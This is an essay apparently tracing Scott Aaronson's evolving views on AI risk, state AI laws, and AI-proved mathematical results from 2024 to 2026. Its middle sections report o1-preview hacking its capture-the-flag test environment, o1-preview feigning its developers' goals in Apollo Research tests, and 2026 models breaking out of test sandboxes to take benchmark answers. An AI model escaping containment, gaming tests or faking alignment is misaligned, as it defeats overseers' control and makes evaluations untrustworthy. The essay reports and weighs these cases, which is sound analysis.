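Newsom's focus on how people use AI resembles the view of Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who wanted to regulate applications, not models. A reader had raised Ng's view with Aaronson in September, and Aaronson replied that if almost anyone could modify a model to start a pandemic or build a chemical weapon, governments would have to restrict the model itself. He noted that they restrict nuclear bombs, even though people could also have used them to dig canals. This is a good reply to Ng if such models are coming, but that was the point in dispute.

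In *Sad times*, Aaronson wrote that society could not leave AI to the free market, just as it could not have left thermonuclear weapons to it. He also wrote that he was not a Yudkowskyan and never had been. When a reader, Edan Maor, asked what he meant by the word, Aaronson explained that he rejected the claim that superintelligence would, by default, kill everyone almost instantly. He accepted the weaker claim that nobody could confidently say what kind of world it would lead to or whether people would like it. He thought this uncertainty was reason enough to worry, since superintelligence now looked like a realistic prospect. Later that month, in *Archive for October, 2024*, Aaronson (2024) placed himself between those who expect almost certain death unless AI research stops and those who want "the good guys" to race ahead.

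Aaronson gave no dates or probabilities in these posts. Kokotajlo, who saw a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, understood him to think it would not arrive before the end of the decade.

### The comparison with 1939

Hyman Rosen, a regular commenter, was glad that attempts to control AI were failing. Aaronson asked him to imagine someone assessing the dangers of nuclear energy in 1939 who could consider only harms that had already happened. That person would find a few cases of radiation poisoning and conclude that controlling the spread of enriched uranium was a hysterical overreaction.

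Rosen and several others replied that physicists in 1939 had good scientific reasons to expect a bomb. A commenter called Opt said that those physicists had equations for the energy of the explosion, whereas nobody had a theory connecting a larger language model to a catastrophe. Aaronson answered that decent estimates of a bomb's power did not exist until about 1943. He said that people in 1939 did not realise that separating out one form of uranium would greatly reduce the amount a bomb needed, which is why Einstein and Leo Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt described a bomb that would have to travel by ship. He conceded that nobody could predict how much more capable AI would become with more computing power, but he did not find that reassuring.

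Aaronson was right about the history, and his example is a good argument against waiting for proven harm. It is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. The physicists of 1939 could not calculate the size of the explosion, but they knew of a specific process, the chain reaction, that might produce one. Aaronson had also chosen a fear that came true. Rosen cited the belief in 1999 that computer date errors would bring down society, which proved false. Another commenter added that the movement against nuclear weapons gained ground only in the 1960s, long after people had seen what the weapons did.

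When Opt and others kept asking for a specific route to disaster, Aaronson linked to what he called the standard answer. As Opt described it, the answer compares safe outcomes to the Moon, which takes up so little of the sky that a rocket will miss it unless someone aims carefully. If safe outcomes are that rare, disaster is the default, which is close to the Yudkowskyan claim that Aaronson himself rejected.

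### o1 and the hacked test

Aaronson thought AI was already well past its equivalent of 1939, and probably past its equivalent of 1942, when physicists achieved the first working nuclear chain reaction. He cited the steady gains from more data and computing power, and an incident involving o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, which was trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. The model had formed and carried out its own plan to pass a test by hacking the environment the test ran in. He said almost everyone had once agreed that such an event would set off a "fire alarm", but that it drew little attention when it happened.

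OpenAI (2024) described the incident in the system card for o1-preview, the safety report that accompanied the model's release. In the test, a "capture the flag" exercise, the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used a version of the model without the extra safety training that the public version received. A bug stopped the target system from starting. The model searched the network and found that a configuration mistake had exposed the controls of the computer running the test. It tried to repair the target, failed, and used the controls to start a new copy that displayed the hidden text.

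Aaronson's account is therefore correct, but the details make the event less alarming. OpenAI had told the model to hack something and had not told it to leave the test equipment alone. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, like the troubleshooting it would expect from a system administrator, but also saw elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. OpenAI rated the model's hacking risk as low. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, the final version solved 43% of the high-school-level challenges and none of the college-level ones.

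The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), thought the model hadn't really "gone rogue", since its testers had asked for hacking and had left their own computer very easy to hack. Rosen cited the essay as a reason not to be impressed. Aaronson said Rosen had completely misunderstood it, because its real subject was people's ability to stop being impressed by anything AI does. Each was describing half of the essay, in which Alexander played down the incident and then worried that every future warning sign would look just as dull once someone explained it.

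The behaviour did not immediately become more common. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December, reported no such shortcuts from the finished o1 on its hacking tests. In the September system card, Aaronson could have found evidence closer to his older concern about deception. It reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had strongly prompted o1-preview to pursue a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes. The model sometimes pretended to share those wishes so that it could pursue the goal it had been given after release. Apollo did not believe that the model could cause a catastrophe this way. A 2026 incident would be much harder to describe as troubleshooting. OpenAI models broke out of an isolated hacking test through a previously unknown software flaw and took the answers from another company's servers.

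### The laws that followed

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models pass the same threshold of 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), a tenth of the maximum under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a model at that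 bill's cost threshold.

California thus adopted the safety plans and whistleblower protection that Aaronson had defended, but not SB 1047's broader liability for failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 also lacks a clause on derivatives, which he had considered indispensable. Like SB 1047, it covers only the largest models, and it leaves smaller ones to possible future legislation. Newsom still signed it, which gives some support to Aaronson's suspicion that small models were not the real reason for the veto. But the new bill also drew on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, which is consistent with Newsom's request for better evidence.

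Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It restores SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 restores the outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require large developers to get them every year. The requirement begins in 2028, two years later than it would have under SB 1047.

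## From o3 to machine-proved theorems: what Aaronson changed his mind about

OpenAI followed o1 with a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, and with GPT-5 in August 2025. In 2024, Aaronson had tried the first reasoning models on problems from his own research, with much less success than he had a year later. In September 2025, he reported in *The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, 2025) that GPT-5 had found a key technical step in one of his proofs, which no AI had done for any of his earlier papers.

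### The step that GPT-5 supplied

The proof appears in *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA*, by Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen (2025). QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Merlin, an all-powerful prover who may be lying, sends Arthur a quantum state as evidence that the answer to some question is yes, and Arthur tests it on a quantum computer. Arthur accepts some state with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is yes, and accepts every state with probability at most 1/3 if it is no. He can raise the 2/3 very close to 1, but nobody knew whether he could always reach exactly 1. In June 2025, Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen got within 1/exp(exp(n)) of 1, where n measures the size of the problem, using a method that treats Arthur's test as a black box. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no black-box method could get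 closer.

They had to study a matrix E(θ) that changes as a number θ goes from 0 to 1, and in particular its largest eigenvalue. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches some direction.) They needed to show that this eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then stay absurdly close to 1 over a long stretch of θ. The entries of the matrix were polynomials of limited degree, and mathematicians know a lot about how abruptly such functions can change. The largest eigenvalue is a more awkward function, so those results did not apply to it directly. GPT-5 suggested looking at a different quantity:

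Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = 1/(1 − λ₁(θ)) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N(θ))

Here λ₁ to λ_N are all the eigenvalues. If any of them comes very close to 1, its term becomes enormous and so does the sum. But the sum is a ratio of polynomials whose degree Aaronson and Witteveen could bound. Such a function cannot jump from a modest value to an enormous one and stay there unless its degree is very high, which gave them the limit they wanted.

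GPT-5's first answer was confident and wrong. Aaronson explained the error, and they went back and forth for about half an hour until his eighth prompt produced a usable function. He thought he and Witteveen would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two, but he would have called GPT-5's idea clever if a student had suggested it.

Several commenters were less impressed. Sasho Nikolov pointed out that earlier researchers had used the same function for the same purpose, to control how close a matrix's largest eigenvalue gets to 1. Tarun Kathuria thought this made it a weak example of AI collaboration, because the method was very likely in the model's training data. Aaronson added a note agreeing that the function "should have" been obvious to him. He said that an AI able to supply such ideas was still a very big deal, because it speeds up discovery as well as the write-up. That seems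 right to me, because much of research consists of noticing that a known tool fits a new problem, but it is a smaller claim than the post's title suggests.

Another commenter, Phillip Harris, then proposed using det(I − E(θ)), the product of all the terms 1 − λᵢ. The determinant is a plain polynomial, and Aaronson expected it to simplify the argument and settle a question the paper had left open. Harris became a coauthor, and Aaronson joked that human supremacy had been restored for now.

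In the same thread, a reader named Mark predicted that AI might need several more decades to learn from as little data as people do, and that researchers' jobs were safe until then. Aaronson called this timeline plausible but noted that it now counted as pessimistic in the field. A year later, his list of recent AI-assisted results included Sabee Grewal and Dorian Rudolph's proof that Arthur can reach exactly 1 after all.

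### "The Age of Wonders and Terrors"

Aaronson's tone changed during 2026. *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category* (Aaronson, 2026) includes his account of a March university panel on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Speaking there, he recalled telling Yudkowsky and others, 15 to 20 years earlier, that they had read too much science fiction, and said people should now retire that objection for good. In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Aaronson allowed that AI might so far be finding results that mathematicians had missed by accident. When commenters replied that Erdős's problems were not serious mathematics, unlike algebraic geometry, he asked whether anyone really doubted that algebraic geometry would be next. That summer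 Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the best-known questions in that field.

He set out his full argument on 15 September in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). It starts from the view he and other sceptics held around 2006, that it was wildly implausible for a superintelligence to burst out of some hacker's basement without warning. If AI were ever going to take over, they said, there would be warning signs first, and the time to panic would be when those appeared. AI agents would escape containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals. Then AI would solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

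He then argued that the signs had appeared. During the summer, AIs had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its model showed that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. The work built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI spent at least roughly $15 million on computation.

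Finally, Aaronson argued that people who name a test in advance must accept the result ("No backsies"). He described his position as the sceptical view of 2006, updated honestly for 2026. He said that if he had seen the past few weeks' news twenty years earlier, it would have looked to him like the start of a Singularity, a period of AI progress too fast for anyone to foresee the human future. He granted that talk of AI doom resembles an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a prophet, but wrote that nobody now had to accept a prophecy because the evidence was on the front page.

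The argument is strongest against people who did set that test, and Aaronson is plainly one of them. He offered no quotations to show how many others did, though his memory that even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed is believable. His claim that the signs have all appeared is weaker, because the prediction about mathematics came true more completely than the one about hostile machines. The sceptics described agents with strange goals of their own, whereas Aaronson himself had written in August that the AIs that broke out were "merely" trying to cheat on the benchmarks they had been given.

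It also seems slightly odd to treat these events as a defeat for the sceptics of 2006, who correctly predicted that warnings would come before any catastrophe. Their mistake was to think this would not happen in their lifetimes. If anything, a decade of visible progress, which Aaronson dated from AlphaGo's victory at Go, fits his old gradual picture better than it fits an overnight takeover.

### What he conceded about Yudkowsky

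In the same essay, Aaronson conceded more than he had in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge facing civilisation in their lifetimes would be, "and you and I were wrong about it". He said he would ask himself every day why he had been wrong.

Aaronson conceded AI's importance, but he did not say he had come to agree with Yudkowsky that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. In the essay he gave no probability of extinction, did not revisit his 2% estimate from 2023, and gave no date for a catastrophe. He wrote that enormous uncertainty remained about what the rest of people's lives would look like. The one thing he no longer doubted was that they would mostly revolve around AI and how well people direct it toward human flourishing. In August he had said he doubted that this was literally "our last year alive".

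In his post of 20 November, Aaronson set up a joke by writing that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. The forecast was theirs, though readers could easily mistake it for his own timeline.

In September he urged mathematical researchers to consider moving into alignment, but he did not demand a particular law then either. He also endorsed an open letter by 25 Fields Medalists, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, because he shared its values, though he acknowledged the critics' point that it made no clear request. He wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics for as long as possible, partly because he worried about handing everything to systems that might be misaligned. He came closest to a political demand that year in March, when he reviewed the documentary *The AI Doc*.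 He summarised its message as a call for citizens to make their leaders ensure that AI develops in a pro-human direction, since the companies could not leave the race on their own, and said he would have a hard time improving on it.

### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), writing on *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day, called it "The Mathocalypse". He was most struck by a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Suppose you want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is intractable if P ≠ NP, but a fast method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard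 as finding the best division, and that similar limits apply to many other problems.

The proof came with a Lean certificate, a version in which a computer can check every step, but almost no human understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked toward proving the conjecture for many years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

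In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for every operation on a set of quantum bits, some table of yes-or-no answers would let a quantum computer carry out the operation efficiently. In another proof in the release, OpenAI's model showed that such a table always exists, though it gave no efficient way to build it. Aaronson wrote that most people in the field had expected the opposite, evidently including himself.

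He did better on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved it with an internal Claude model, as he reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d in many variables, each either 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably as the variables change. It says that at least one variable must by itself have an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d.

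The result is linked to quantum computing through polynomials. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the input. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, and continue until the polynomial is nearly constant, which gives the answer. This works for most inputs and takes only polynomially more reads than the quantum algorithm did. So on yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers don't need dramatically fewer reads than ordinary ones. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, wrote on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the result rules out only a speedup that he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and that it doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers because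 that algorithm exploits a regular pattern.

He was pleased to have been right, but disappointed that people had not got there first. He thought they very likely would have, given some more years.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explained the original 1859 version in terms of prime numbers. Suppose each whole number x were prime at random, with probability 1/ln(x). The hypothesis is that the true number of primes up to n differs from the number this would give by little more than the square root of n, the sort of error one would expect from chance. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he had told them not to be sure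 of such things any more.

He bet that the proof would stand. Lean has bugs, he wrote, and a motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to "prove" something false, but he saw no sign that this had happened. Several AI results without Lean certificates had needed a retraction, but none with them had. Five days later he was assuming that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise.

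That was in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), his reaction to a result on multiplying matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81, and decades of work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many of Aaronson's colleagues were confident that 2 was the true value. He had always said he saw no strong argument for that. OpenAI's October release contained a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, and on 24 November the company released a proof that no method has a smaller exponent.

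Aaronson claimed vindication, and he deserves some for his doubt, but not for a prediction, because he had no strong argument for a number above 2 either. The existence of the second proof shocked him more than the number did. Proving that every possible algorithm must be slow is notoriously difficult, and he had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

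His good record on these questions comes from judging which mathematical statements are true. It is weaker evidence of how well he predicts AI progress, which he seems to have underestimated. In September 2025, he thought AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good. A year later, he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

### 97%, 95%, 96%

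Between those last two proofs, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s that bears directly on P ≠ NP. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger versions follow the same pattern, with many more products. The minus signs let terms cancel, so a fairly short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute even a large determinant. The new proofs show that no such sequence exists for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) steps. This grows faster than any polynomial in n but far more slowly than the 2ⁿ or so steps that the best known method takes.

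A colleague, Daniel Harlow, asked whether this raised his confidence in P ≠ NP. Aaronson answered that he had dropped from 97% to 95% and was now back up to 96%. The drop came after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard NP problem, deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation means that a faster method exists, though P = NP would require a much faster one still. VP ≠ VNP raised his confidence because it is the algebraic version of P ≠ NP, and researchers had long seen it as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP itself.

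A fall from 97% to 95% raises the probability that P = NP by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%, so the changes are larger than they look. The fall was a reasonable response to learning that a related and widely held belief about hardness was false. His view of when someone would settle the question changed more. On 24 November he had no idea whether a proof would come in a day or a year. The next day, after the matrix result, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

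### Rumours about cryptography

Aaronson expected the same machines to find fast algorithms, some of which would break encryption now in use. In the same post of 25 November, he said he was "virtually certain", based on several reliable sources, that the labs were holding back one or more bombshells in cryptography. He was much less confident about what they were and said he did not want to spread unverified rumours, though many people thought he had just done so.

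Two days later, Aaronson (2026) was more precise in *Every call*, a satirical phone conversation with a financial journalist. He said he had specific information about one coming breakthrough, which was theoretical and posed no imminent danger to any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of dangerous breaks, but had no specific information about them. He took them seriously because earlier rumours about the labs' mathematics had proved correct.

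The breakthrough concerned post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The main new standards rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in lattices, which are regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. To keep the keys short, they use lattices with extra symmetry. On 30 November, before the papers were out, Aaronson (2026) explained in *Now It Can Be Told* that an AI had found a quantum algorithm for these symmetrical lattices that needs only slightly more than polynomial time. He gave three reasons not to panic: the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has, it would apparently be impractical even then, and the new systems are apparently still used only alongside older encryption.

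Anthropic then published four papers. According to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an internal research version of Claude had discovered the results, and outside cryptographers saw no practical threat. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the results weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards only slightly. Aaronson had written, more strongly, that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". The two descriptions may be compatible, because an algorithm can be a great advance for enormous lattices but make little difference at the sizes people use.

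His statement of 27 November therefore held up very well. The one of 25 November was looser. Within a few lines he had moved from algorithms that would break deployed systems to the labs' secret bombshells, and nothing announced by early December broke a deployed system. The rumours of something worse had not been confirmed either. He said in his defence that he had refused to lie when readers asked him directly, which is fair, but he could have declined to answer without lying.

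He also predicted that cryptographers would have to fall back on less symmetrical lattices with longer keys, as he had suggested to people in 2022. The immediate advice, however, was to move quickly to post-quantum encryption. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others had joined the US National Security Agency in urging this.

### From mathematics to other work

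Mathematics is unusually favourable for AI because a model can try an enormous number of arguments and a program such as Lean can reject every one that fails. Hacking is similar, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. Both warning signs in Aaronson's September essay thus come from areas where, unlike in most jobs, a machine can check success. In his Aaronson Thesis of 2024, he had predicted that AI would win in such areas.

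Even in mathematics, machine checking covers only part of the work. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that anyone can follow it, which was Moshkovitz's complaint about the Unique Games paper. Aaronson thought people might need years to understand the new solutions.

Some researchers were still doing that part themselves. Aaronson reported that on 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

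Some of Aaronson's readers wanted to see results outside mathematics. One asked when all this computing power would produce a longer-lasting phone battery, and another wanted cures for diseases. Aaronson's answer, from May, was that people should look at the trend of the previous four years and say what they think will stop it. That is a sensible challenge in mathematics, where his critics kept naming limits that AI then passed. The trend is harder to measure in other fields. He described an experiment in which someone posted a Monet painting online, said it was AI-generated, and asked what made it worse than a real one, and art lovers explained at length that it was lifeless.

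In his 2024 lecture, Aaronson said he never wanted to frame anything he had made with AI. In May 2026 he asked GPT-5.5 Pro for a story about the earliest Israelites, and the result was the first AI-written story he wanted to read more than once. He knew the model could produce a thousand more like it, and that it was silly to attach much weight to the one he happened to get, "and yet somehow I did".

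Aaronson has not claimed that AI must progress as fast in other fields as it does in mathematics. In September he wrote that the Singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still unloaded the dishwasher. By 25 November he hoped it would stay uneven, and that the singularity would be limited to the part of the world that deals with hard mathematical problems.
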